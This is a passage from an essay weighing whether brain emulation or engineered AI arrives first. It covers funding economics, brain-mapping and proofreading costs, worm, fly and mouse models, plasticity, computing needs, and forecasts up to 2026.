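A company that improves a machine-learning system a little can usually sell the improvement. In the 1990s Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs built a neural network that read handwritten numbers, and banks used it to process cheques even though it could do almost nothing else. Later networks transcribed speech, chose advertisements and translated web pages, and each gave somebody a reason to pay for the next. A partial emulation of a human brain can't do a person's job. No firm will hire an emulated accountant that can read the accounts but forgets them at once, or goes mad after an hour.

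This is a reason to expect engineered AI first even if both routes are equally hard. Suppose each dollar that a company spends on improving its product brings in r dollars, and the company spends all of that on the next improvement. After n rounds, a budget that began at B has become

B × r^n

If r is 1.3 and a round takes a year, a budget of $100 million a year grows to $19 billion a year after 20 years. An emulation project that starts with the same $100 million has nothing to sell at the end of the first year, so it has to persuade someone to give it another $100 million every year until it succeeds.

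If r is 0.9, the $100 million budget instead shrinks to $12 million over the same period. Something like this happened to AI in the late 1980s, when companies stopped buying "expert systems", programs made of hand-written rules, because they were expensive to maintain. The commercial argument therefore works only if improvements earn more than they cost, or if investors believe they soon will.

### When an emulation starts to earn money

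Hanson accepted that emulation has no early sales. In *Emulations Go Foom*, one of the 2008 posts he and Yudkowsky later collected, he wrote that an emulation has little direct value if its cost, adjusted for its speed, is higher than any human wage. But he wrote that the exclusive right to make one that costs less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars.

The first emulation could be a long way from that point. One rough 2026 estimate is that a human emulation would need about 20,000 of the graphics processors that AI companies use, which would cost $40,000 an hour to rent. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. Even if the emulation ran at five times human speed, the work a professional does in an hour would cost $8,000, or 40 times as much. Estimates of the computing power needed vary enormously, so the gap could be much larger or smaller.

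Hanson also expected investors to start later than they should. He thought it might be worthwhile for society to pay for a trillion-dollar project with a 1% chance of success, which would require success to be worth at least $100 trillion. But he doubted that anyone in charge of a trillion dollars would believe the project was feasible, because there are "too many smart-looking idiots making crazy claims around". The investors would also keep only a small part of the value they created. So the dozens of groups in his scenario wait until an attempt costs less than a billion dollars.

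The cost of an attempt therefore has to fall a thousandfold between when emulation becomes worth trying and when people try it. At the rate computing prices fall in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, this would take 11 to 19 years. Even Hanson's scenario for how emulation could succeed includes a delay of a decade or two that a product with early sales would largely avoid.

### What a distant prize is worth today

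A big enough prize can make up for a long wait. Suppose an emulation project has a 20% chance of a $10 trillion payoff in 30 years and earns nothing before then. Its value to an investor today is

V = p × S × k / (1 + d)^t

where p is the chance of success, S the payoff, k the share of it that the investor keeps, d the yearly return she requires and t the number of years she has to wait.

| Wait | Required return | Share kept | Value today |
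|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 10% | All | $115 billion |
| 30 years | 20% | All | $8.4 billion |
| 30 years | 10% | 5% | $5.7 billion |
| 30 years | 20% | 5% | $0.4 billion |
| 10 years | 20% | 5% | $16 billion |

These values need to be compared with the cost. The essay from Asimov Press gives a rough guess of tens of billions of dollars for the first human emulation. Suppose it costs $30 billion, spread in equal payments over the whole wait. Later payments are also worth less today, so over 30 years the total is worth about $9.4 billion today at a 10% required return and $5 billion at 20%. An investor who keeps the whole prize should then fund the project at either rate, while one who keeps 5% should refuse. If the wait is only ten years, the payments are worth $12.6 billion today at 20%, and even the investor who keeps 5% should fund it.

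So for an investor who does this calculation, the lack of earlier sales is a deterrent only when the wait is long and she can keep little of the gain. A high required return makes the wait count more heavily against investing.

Emulation does badly on all of these. Venture capital funds, which back risky young companies, usually last about ten years, and their investors want high returns. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, so the 5% in the example may be too high. Hanson expected copycats to profit more than the pioneers, and doubted that the leading project would be much more than a year ahead. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands. He added that a chief executive who expects emulations to upset the economic system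 has little reason to work for profits inside it.

Competitors could also copy AI companies' work, and governments could seize it, but investors have still given these companies enormous sums. Investors can recover some of their money long before AI is capable enough for a government to want to seize it.

Investors don't always need sales, though. A company developing a drug may go ten years without selling anything, and only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches patients. People invest because each successful trial raises the company's value, so early backers can sell their shares at a profit. An emulated mouse that behaved like a real one could raise an emulation company's value in the same way. It would earn next to nothing, but it would make people much more confident that a human emulation was possible. If the mouse failed, investors could stop paying, so they would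 not risk the full $30 billion at the start.

The comparison with drug development is the best answer to the claim that a half-finished emulation is worth nothing. But a drug company has a patent that stops competitors from copying its drug for years, and it knows that sick people will want it. An emulation company has less protection, and its investors have to guess what the market will look like in 30 years.

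### The money behind engineered AI

Early funders of engineered AI were also willing to wait for revenue. Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, when it had no significant product, and OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit with pledges from wealthy donors. Sales came later and grew quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026) in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*.

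The latest figures are less certain. In September 2026 Axios, citing anonymous sources, reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* that OpenAI had more than tripled its sales again. A month earlier, Reuters had relied on a single source for *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*.

The largest technology companies are spending far more than this. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Much of it goes on data centres and their chips.

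If the reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in less than a fifth of what those four companies plan to spend, so each improvement in AI does not literally pay for the next. Alphabet and Meta can pay for data centres from advertising, and Amazon from its shops and cloud business. They too are betting on future sales, but they can check every few months whether customers are buying more, which nobody can do for emulation.

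### The money behind emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the aims of brain emulation. If they include related work in neuroscience, hardware and software, the number is probably still below 5,000. Another rough estimate puts spending specifically on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. If the annual figure is $30 million, the four technology companies planned to spend that much every 22 minutes.

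The comparison overstates the gap in research, because data centres mostly serve customers and run training jobs. Emulation researchers also benefit a lot from work that others pay for. They run their models on the same graphics processors as AI companies, and Google's researchers build software that traces neurons.

The gap also doesn't prove that investors stay away because of the timing of the payoff. They would also stay away if they thought emulation was impossible, or a century off. Brain–computer interfaces, which are devices that read signals from the brain or send signals into it, offer a somewhat useful comparison. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion of financing, including commitments, for 31 companies that make them or closely related devices. Neuralink accounts for $1.24 billion of that total.

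Brain-implant companies also have to do difficult work on living brains and get regulators to approve what they sell. But an implant that records from a thousand neurons, a tiny fraction of the brain, can already help a paralysed person move a cursor. Investors will evidently pay for neuroscience when a small part of the final goal is useful. This only partly supports the commercial argument, because the devices are also much closer to working than a human emulation is.

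### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

In theory, governments should be better investors in emulation than companies, because they can accept a lower return and count the benefits to everyone, including those who copy the work. At a 3% required return, the hypothetical project is worth about $820 billion today.

Two governments funded large brain models. In 2005 the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project at EPFL, a Swiss federal university in Lausanne, with a supercomputer from IBM. The Swiss government became its main funder. In a 2009 talk, Markram said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2015 his team published a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a rat's cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses.

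The Blue Brain team recorded from neurons in many rats and used rules, such as how often branches of two cells come close to each other, to work out where the synapses would probably be. The model was therefore a detailed simulation of typical rat tissue, not a copy of the wiring in any one rat's brain. The project ended in 2024, after almost 20 years without needing to sell anything.

The European Union took up Markram's larger plan in 2013 as the Human Brain Project, which officials advertised as a ten-year, billion-euro effort. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticised the project's narrow aims and management and threatened a boycott. Many thought it was far too early to simulate a human brain. Markram lost his leading role the following year, and the project turned towards brain atlases, shared databases and new kinds of computer. It ended in 2023, having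 cost about €600 million, roughly two thirds of it from the EU.

The Human Brain Project's budget was about €60 million a year, probably more than the world now spends specifically on emulation. Governments will pay for a long project with no product, but they want results along the way, and scientists competing for the same grants will object if they don't see any. After scientists protested, the project spent its budget on work that was useful in itself.

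Even with more money, Markram probably could not have simulated a human brain by 2019, because nobody had yet mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, let alone a person's. The two projects are evidence that public money can sustain brain modelling for decades, but they are poor evidence of how fast a well-funded emulation project would advance today.

Public funders have since spent more on mapping brains than on modelling them. Asimov Press reports that the US National Institutes of Health began a programme in 2023 to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and to build what scientists would need for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, had earlier paid for a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, hoping to improve machine learning by finding out which algorithms the cortex uses. The agency wanted brain-inspired AI,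 but its money also advanced brain mapping, which emulation needs.

### Who pays for emulation companies now

Eon Systems, the start-up behind the disputed fruit fly upload, has raised $3.5 million in a seed round led by Protocol Labs, a technology company best known for decentralised file storage. The figure comes from Untapped Ventures, one of the investors. According to Fortune's *Two neurosurgeons raised 25 million betting brain cells can someday outcompute silicon* (2026), a start-up that wants to compute with living neurons raised seven times as much in its own seed round.

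Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and a human brain eventually, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The guess in the Asimov Press essay is that a convincing mouse emulation will cost about a billion dollars, some time in the 2030s. Eon has raised less than half a percent of that. A start-up has good reason to promise a mouse emulation soon, because investors who want their money back within ten years can't wait until the late 2040s for a human one.

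Donors pay for some of the field's groundwork. Zanichelli and colleagues received funding for their report from Fieldcrest, the Foresight Institute and the consultancy of Max Schons, one of the report's main contributors. They want more long-term funding for specialised start-ups and for "focused research organisations", non-profits that set out to build one tool or dataset. E11 Bio, for example, is developing a way to label neurons so that software can tell them apart.

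Such organisations are quite well suited to emulation's payoff problem. Donors don't need to keep any of the gain, so they can fund the work even if copycats make all the profit. They can also pay for a single missing tool without funding everything that comes after it. But few donors have tens of billions of dollars, and most who do want to spend it on other things.

### Things to sell along the way

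Emulation research may produce more that people would buy than the commercial argument implies. It requires better microscopes, software for tracing cells and models of how neurons respond to chemicals, all of which are wanted by people outside the field. Zanichelli and colleagues write that clinicians hope to test treatments for brain disorders on emulations, which would save some of the time and cost of trials in living subjects.

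Drug testing could matter most, because it would fund the part of emulation that is hardest to predict. A drug company that wants to know how a compound affects epilepsy might pay for an accurate model of one brain region, since it doesn't need a whole brain or a particular person's memories. To be accurate, the model would need to include the cells' receptors and the ways synapses change, which the builders of an emulation also need to know.

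Other by-products help engineered AI more than they help emulation. SpiNNcloud, a German company founded in 2021, sells computers based on a chip that researchers developed in the Human Brain Project. In 2025 a European Union programme to support generative AI selected the company for €10 million in grants and investment, according to EBRAINS's *Brain-Tech in action*. SpiNNcloud markets its brain-inspired hardware as using less energy. A founder of the start-up that computes with living neurons told Fortune that the start-up also makes mathematical models of how the neurons respond to information.

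The spillover argument also applies to commercial incentives. A company that studies brains and needs money next year will find many more customers for AI than for unfinished emulations. Its researchers may learn things that emulation needs, but its managers have a reason to direct that work toward AI instead. Even Untapped Ventures tells its readers that Eon's work could speed up AI by supplying "biological blueprints for intelligence".

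### Miller's billion-dollar bots

James Miller expected funding for brain emulation to arrive suddenly. His guest post *Billion Dollar Bots*, in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, begins with an emulation whose builders accept a large financial loss for prestige and a place in history.

Miller imagined a group with $300 million to spend on computing. It would do better to rent a much larger computer when other customers don't need it than to buy one for $300 million. If a thousand hours were enough to prove that the emulation worked, he thought the group could use about $3 billion of hardware. If the emulation ran at a tenth of human speed, it would have about a hundred hours of experience in that time, which is plenty for a conversation.

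After that, everybody would expect emulations to become cheap, because computers were getting cheaper every year. Miller thought that governments would spend trillions on crash programmes, and that the United States and China might both neglect safety for fear of losing the race. Hanson replied that there need not be a race to win, but he too expected news of even a very expensive success to attract enormous investment.

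The history of language models supports the view that one convincing demonstration can change what investors believe faster than many papers can. OpenAI had been building such models for years when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the product's sudden popularity set off a surge of investment across the industry.

However, Miller's scenario is more about the years after the first emulation than the years before it. Someone might fund the last thousand hours of computing for prestige, but is less likely to fund the decades of scanning and modelling research needed first. The flood of money after the first demonstration would make emulations cheaper sooner, but it would come too late to help produce that demonstration.

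Miller also assumed that nothing else would be doing the work when emulations became cheap, and the value of the prize depends on that. In the invented example, the 20% was only the chance that emulation would succeed. If an investor also thinks there is an 80% chance that engineered AI will have taken the market by then, the $115 billion falls to $23 billion, and the $0.4 billion falls to about $84 million. Every new data centre that makes engineered AI more likely to succeed makes emulation a worse investment for her.

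A collapse in AI investment would reverse part of this. The potential payoff from brain emulation would look bigger again, and owners of idle data centres would be glad to rent out their processors at the sort of prices Miller had in mind.

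## 2024 to 2026: how far scanning and modelling of brains have come

Biologists published the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but nobody published a complete one for an adult fruit fly's brain until 2024. A mouse has roughly 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a person has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse.

Better software made the map of the fly's brain possible. By 2018 a team had photographed the whole brain with an electron microscope and traced 120 neurons as a trial, which took an average of 11.2 hours each. The FlyWire project then had software trace the neurons first, and people corrected its mistakes, which took about 19 minutes per neuron. The corrections still added up to 33 years of human work. The finished map has more than 50 million synapses.

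Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's map cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, counting everything from preparing the tissue to proofreading. Recent work on zebrafish larvae costs roughly $100 per neuron. A larva has about 100,000 neurons, so mapping its whole brain costs around $10 million, only about twice the cost of mapping the worm's 300 neurons.

### Tracing a mouse's neurons

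Mouse neurons are much larger than fly neurons and have more branches. Proofreading a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, according to Asimov Press, and costs about $1,000.

Long fibres are especially difficult because one mistake can detach everything beyond it. A fibre a millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if the slices are 20 nanometres apart, and the software has to follow it correctly from each image to the next. Suppose the software loses the fibre once in every 10,000 images. The chance that it follows the whole fibre is then

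0.9999^50,000 ≈ 0.007

or less than 1%. If it loses the fibre only once in a million images, the chance rises to 95%. But some fibres in the human brain run for 10 centimetres and would cross five million images, which brings the chance back below 1%.

The largest detailed map of mouse brain, made by a group of laboratories called the MICrONS consortium, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains around 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly has. Software found 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025, people had proofread just over 1,700 of the neurons' outgoing fibres. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse over six days, so they can compare the wiring with what the same animal's neurons did.

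Another team mapped a similarly sized piece of human cortex that surgeons had removed during an operation for epilepsy. It contains about 16,000 cells. Experts had proofread 104 of them by the first release, spending more than 3.5 hours on each. At that rate, proofreading a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work by 150 million people.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and that proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The project could take 17 years. Proofreading would cost $100 to $300 per neuron, well below the $1,000 in the Asimov Press essay. The difference may be partly because about 52 million of the mouse's roughly 70 million neurons are in the cerebellum, where most neurons are very small.

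### Two ways to reduce proofreading

In 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tool for tracing neurons. It uses a neural network trained on thousands of correctly traced neurons to check whether joining two fragments would produce a realistic one. Asimov Press reports that this cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. That would lower the proofreading cost in the Wellcome estimate to between $90 million and $260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging. Nobody has yet tried the tool on a whole mouse brain. Still, PATHFINDER can process about 67,000 cubic micrometres in an hour, whereas in 2008 a person needed an hour or two to trace just one by hand.

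E11 Bio makes neurons look different from one another. Its researchers use viruses to deliver genes to a living mouse's brain that make each neuron produce its own combination of 18 proteins. After the mouse dies, antibodies colour the proteins. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2^18, or about 262,000, combinations. A mouse has far more neurons than that, but the tracing software mainly needs to distinguish fibres that run close together. The labels also let it match the two ends of a fibre across a gap of hundreds of micrometres, so a damaged slice does less harm. In a test on a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, the labels made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

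This would complicate human emulation because neurons have to be alive to make the proteins. Someone who wanted a copy of their brain would need to receive the viruses before they died, and the method could not help with a brain already preserved.

Asimov Press suggests that with these improvements, a complete mouse map might take about five years and cost $100 million, though the same essay elsewhere puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. Funding isn't assured even at these prices. In 2025, changing priorities at the US National Institutes of Health seem to have affected a $33 million Harvard-led project to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain. The technical work appears to be continuing without the agency's support.

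### From a mouse to a person

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller beams, each of which scans its own patch of tissue. Allowing for time spent changing samples and making repairs, such a machine records up to 200 million voxels per second. A voxel is a three-dimensional pixel, in this case a cube 10 nanometres wide. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10^17 of them, so one machine would need

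(5 × 10^17) / (2 × 10^8) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds

which is about 80 years. Twenty machines could therefore do the job in four years, as Zanichelli and colleagues calculate. This is a projection, and nobody has yet scanned a whole mouse brain in this way.

A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, 2,400 times that of a mouse brain. If the work grows in proportion to volume, one machine would need

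80 × 2,400 = 192,000 years.

Jefferis and colleagues (2023), cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, give an estimate of the same order. They estimate that finishing a human scan within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, or 300,000 years of machine time. Each microscope costs between $500,000 and $10 million, so 30,000 would cost between $15 billion and $300 billion. Maintaining them for three to five years would cost about as much again.

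Asimov Press guesses that a first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion at current prices for microscopes and storage, assuming proofreading becomes almost entirely automatic. But it guesses that the first complete human emulation would cost tens of billions, which makes sense only if scanning gets much cheaper by then.

### Swelling the tissue

Expansion microscopy might make brain scanning cheaper. An ordinary light microscope can't separate objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, while the gap between two neurons at a synapse is only 20 to 30 nanometres wide. Researchers therefore soak the tissue in a gel, similar to the absorbent material in nappies, that swells and expands the tissue evenly in every direction. If the tissue becomes 16 times as wide, a microscope that resolves 250 nanometres can distinguish details that were originally about 16 nanometres apart. One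 version, LICONN, has achieved a resolution of about 20 nanometres across the image and 50 in depth, enough to trace neurons in mouse cortex.

The method also preserves chemical information that an electron microscope mostly misses. Researchers can wash the swollen tissue with antibodies that attach to a particular protein and glow, then repeat the process for other proteins. A team has mapped more than 20 proteins in a single piece of mouse brain this way. Such stains can show which receptors a synapse has, which researchers need to know to model a cell.

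LICONN is still slow. It imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, or about 1.3 cubic millimetres in a year of continuous work. At that rate, one microscope would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, records voxels 56 times as fast and costs no more than about $250,000, but its images are far too coarse for tracing every neuron. A microscope with ExA-SPIM's speed and LICONN's resolution would need about 16,000 years for a human brain. Enough microscopes to do that in one year would cost about $4 billion, and each extra round of staining would add time.

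No such microscope exists, and nobody has tried expansion on anything close to the size of a human brain. Tissue that expands to 16 times its width takes up 4,096 times the volume, so a 1.2-litre brain would swell to nearly 5,000 litres. Technicians would have to process it in a huge number of thin slices, and all the slices would have to swell in the same way for them to fit back together.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

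The worm shows how long it can take to get good cell models. In 2011, a volunteer project called OpenWorm began building a complete simulated worm. The volunteers had the worm's wiring diagram, but they had electrical measurements for only a small number of its ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles through a cell's membrane. They had to fill in the rest with figures from other species.

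A more recent model, BAAIWorm, released in 2024, includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, and its simulated worm crawls in a realistic zigzag towards food. But its builders checked their models of single neurons against recordings from only five cells, and used those five to set the properties of the others. They then adjusted the synapses until the overall activity looked like a real worm's. Zanichelli and colleagues call it a significant advance, but note that it still needs the remaining neurons and more kinds of behaviour.

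The wiring diagram leaves out some of the ways the worm's neurons communicate. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time in living worms and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genes encode more than 300 such chemicals.

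Recording a worm's neurons is also hard. The best recordings cover about half of them, partly because the animal bends and twists so much that software loses track of which cell is which. Combining data from several worms is of limited help, since as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between worms.

Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next, without using detailed cell models. The predictions were good for about 20 time steps, or less than 20 seconds. If predictions kept improving with more data at the same rate, extending them to 180 steps would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

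Critics of emulation often point to the failure to emulate the worm. In the Asimov Press essay, Max Schons partly answers them by arguing that small animals can be harder to record than large ones, so this failure doesn't show that bigger brains are hopeless. The worm is also an unusual test case because most of its neurons don't fire spikes. These are fair points, but Hanson had always said that emulation needs good models of every type of cell, and nobody has them even for an animal with 300 neurons.

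### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fly has given more encouraging results. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the FlyWire map into a model of more than 127,000 neurons, and used the same simple equations for all of them. Each model neuron has a voltage that rises or falls as signals arrive and otherwise drifts back to its resting level. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. The effect of neuron i on neuron j is

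w_ij = s_i × n_ij × W

where n_ij is the number of synapses from i to j, and s_i is +1 if neuron i excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. Software had predicted from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and this gave the signs. W is the strength of a single synapse, and it is the same throughout the brain.

The team had to fit only one number, W. They chose a value that made one motor neuron, which helps to extend the fly's feeding tube, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times per second. They then activated other taste neurons and touch-sensing neurons from the antennae in the model, and predicted which cells would respond and which ones the behaviour depended on. When they compared 164 predictions with experiments on real flies, 91% were correct, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu.

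This is some of the best evidence for Hanson's view that a model can ignore most of what happens inside a cell. The model got a lot right even though all its neurons follow the same rule and all its synapses have the same strength. But the tests involved feeding and grooming, in which a strong signal travels quickly from a sense organ towards the muscles. Such simple neurons might be enough to model a reflex but not a memory of where food was yesterday.

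The model also leaves out a lot. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas a real fly's brain is always active. It has no direct electrical junctions between cells, and it treats dopamine as simply exciting its targets. As of Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 report, nobody had simulated a fly's brain with all its neurons active at natural resting rates.

Another model depends more on knowing what a circuit does. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network of about 45,000 neurons from partial maps of the fly's visual system. They didn't know how strong the connections were or how quickly each type of cell responded, so they estimated these values by training the network to detect motion in film clips. The trained cells responded to movement much as real ones do. This method can make up for missing measurements only if the modellers know what the circuit is for. Koene's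 doubts about copying a brain without understanding it apply here, since nobody could write down a training task for most of a human brain.

The virtual fly that Eon Systems showed in 2026 had a body and walked, but critics pointed out that ready-made controllers moved its legs. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) used no copied brain. They trained an ordinary artificial network to control a detailed virtual fly body, and it learned to walk, fly and make rapid turns.

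The controllers partly make up for a gap in the FlyWire map, which covers the brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The nerve cord contains the circuits that move the fly's legs and wings. In 2025, another group published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, with about 166,000 neurons. Modellers can now try to replace the controllers with the fly's own circuits. If the simulated fly still walks, that will be much better evidence than the video.

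### Mice, and models that fit for the wrong reasons

Nobody has a comparable model of a whole mouse brain. In 2020 a team at the Allen Institute for Brain Science published a model of one column of mouse visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The team adjusted the connections until the neurons fired at realistic rates. Three years later, other researchers found that the model produced the wrong pattern of electrical currents. They improved it by changing the strengths of some connections and adding feedback from other parts of the brain.

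Modellers often have this problem because many different settings can produce the same activity. A neuron may fire ten times a second because it gets strong excitation and strong inhibition, or because it gets a little of each. Both versions fit a recording of its firing, but they may behave quite differently under a drug that weakens inhibition.

Machine learning can predict brain activity without copying the brain's wiring. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on recordings of 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. It could predict how the neurons would respond to new films, and it needed fewer recordings from each new mouse because it had already learned from others. By the definitions of Zanichelli and colleagues, this is a simulation. We learn little from it about how to build an emulation, but it is another case in which an engineered method worked before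 anyone had copied the biological system.

### Why most models freeze their synapses

Shiu's model of the fly brain can't learn because its synapse strengths never change. The same is true of most whole-brain models, and an emulated person with fixed synapse strengths could not form a lasting memory.

A single synapse changes in several ways at once. A burst of signals may strengthen or weaken it for a second or less. Longer-lasting changes develop over minutes and hours, and over days and weeks neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. The slower changes depend on which genes the cell switches on and which proteins it makes, so sleep, stress and drugs can affect them.

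To find the rule for one of these changes, an experimenter has to know how strong a synapse was before, which signals reached it, and how strong it was afterwards. Scanning can't show this because it destroys the tissue, so each synapse can be imaged only once. Methods for living tissue are improving, but Zanichelli and colleagues write that reliably tracking how neurons change shape is still largely beyond the field.

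Experimenters can also grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them and measure the result. They have found rules that describe such experiments quite well, but nobody knows whether the rules hold for the much less regular activity of a living brain. It is also unclear how many measurements an emulation would need. A rough 2026 estimate is that a million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

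Small errors in a model's plasticity rules could become large ones. Suppose a model makes a synapse 1% too strong every hour. After a week the synapse is more than five times as strong as it should be, since 1.01^168 ≈ 5.3. Real brains have processes that keep synaptic strength within a normal range, and these would limit the error if the model included them. But these processes are also plasticity rules, so the modellers would have to get them right too.

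One reason to be more hopeful about plasticity is that people differ much more in their wiring than in how their synapses work. Researchers might therefore have to find most of the rules of plasticity only once, whereas they have to scan every new brain from scratch.

### Computing power and memory

Computers have come closer to what emulation needs than scanning or cell models have. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple model neurons would take about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. A single top-end AI chip can compute that fast but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so just storing the model would take four to seven chips.

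Estimates of the computing power needed are uncertain because a little extra detail in each neuron or synapse adds up over the whole brain. Schons's essay for Asimov Press puts the requirement for a mouse brain at 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 50 to 100 times the report's figure, even though Schons also led the work on the report.

The more detailed of the report's two cases for a human brain divides every neuron into five compartments. It requires about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, nearly all for the synapses. That figure is between the 2008 roadmap's estimates for simple spiking neurons and for detailed electrical models. Asimov Press expects a human emulation to need one to three million gigabytes of memory, which would fill about 3,500 to 10,400 chips with 288 gigabytes each.

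The chips have to move the data around as well as store it. Whenever a neuron fires, the computer has to look up thousands of synapses and update the cells on the other side, many of which will be on different chips. Processors then spend most of their time waiting for data. This is the main reason the Fudan team's model ran so slowly, even though it had only about 600 synapses per neuron, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

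Even so, AI companies already run data centres with more than the 20,000 or so graphics processors that Asimov Press thinks a human emulation would need. Their spending on engineered AI has incidentally solved much of the computing problem for emulation. Computing was most often the last component to arrive in Sandberg's 2014 simulation, but at this level of detail it is now unlikely to be last. It would become the main obstacle again if Jones is right that a model must track proteins, because the roadmap's figure for that is about seven million times as high.

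### The data that nobody can collect yet

The worm also shows why faster computers wouldn't be enough. According to Asimov Press, a chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has. The hardware for a simple worm model has therefore existed for about as long as the wiring diagram. Modellers lacked the data to set the numbers in their equations, which Asimov Press and Zanichelli et al. both consider a more basic limit than computing power.

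Better algorithms would help only up to a point. Modellers can already fit their equations to recordings with the same mathematical techniques that train AI systems. But if several sets of numbers fit the recordings equally well, no algorithm can identify the right one. Researchers have to activate or silence particular neurons and measure how the others respond. In the fly, the wiring diagram makes this much easier because only about 0.01% of possible pairs of neurons have a synapse between them, which by one estimate reduces the number of effects to measure by a factor of about 10,000.

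In larger brains, researchers can't record most of the neurons. They have recorded up to a million in a mouse at once, but only about twice a second. To record the spikes of all 70 million, they would need about 200 measurements per neuron per second, or 14 billion per second in total, which is 7,000 times as many as they get now. Brain tissue also scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever record all the neurons in a human brain.

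One proposal is to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine what it does, then use that knowledge to estimate the values needed to model larger brains from scans alone. The first suitable data are arriving. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. They then scanned the same fish with an electron microscope and expected to finish its wiring diagram in 2026. The recording has only about one measurement per second, too slow to show individual spikes, and nobody knows how well findings from a fish will apply to a mammal.

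The largest piece of a human brain anyone has mapped is about a millionth of the whole, but researchers know how to make scanning faster and cheaper, and have been doing so for decades. Cell models are further behind in a more important way, because researchers have no proven method for finding the right parameter values for a brain too large to record, or the plasticity rules for a brain of any size.

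The shortage of data may also affect what kind of emulation arrives first. Schons expects researchers to combine measurements from many brains because no single brain will provide enough. The first human model would then be a generic brain without any particular person's memories, somewhere between brain-inspired AI and an emulation. It might still learn to do a job, but someone would have to train it, much as companies train AI systems today.

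## 2024 to 2026: forecasts of both dates and the chance that emulation comes first

In his essay for Asimov Press, Max Schons estimates that the first emulation of a human brain could be running by the late 2040s. That depends on somebody first emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a young zebrafish's, which he expects to take three to eight years and cost about $100 million. He expects a convincing emulation of a mouse brain to follow in the 2030s. He calls these dates optimistic, and says the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would delay a human emulation until almost 2100 at the latest.

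Schons doesn't expect AI to bring these dates much closer. He thinks it will speed up some steps enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another. Chemistry determines how long it takes to prepare tissue, and people need years of practice to do the work well.

Two other forecasts from 2026 are similar but add little independent evidence. An Allen Institute article from May puts human emulation "a few decades away" and gives the same three to eight years for flies and zebrafish. The article is about the report that Schons led, which one of the institute's researchers co-wrote. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives the mid-2040s at the earliest and relies mainly on Schons's estimate.

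According to the memo, such dates are generally for running a brain for a few seconds, probably with synapses that can't change. An emulation that could hold a job would take longer. The dates also assume modest funding. Spending on the scale of AI's hundreds of billions of dollars would bring them meaningfully closer, but the memo describes such spending as unlikely before AGI.

On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the median of 173 forecasters for *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073 as of October 2025. That is nine years later than the median from Sandberg's 2014 simulation. The range runs from January 2042 to 2207, which on Metaculus is normally the middle half of the combined forecast.

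### How soon forecasters expect engineered AI

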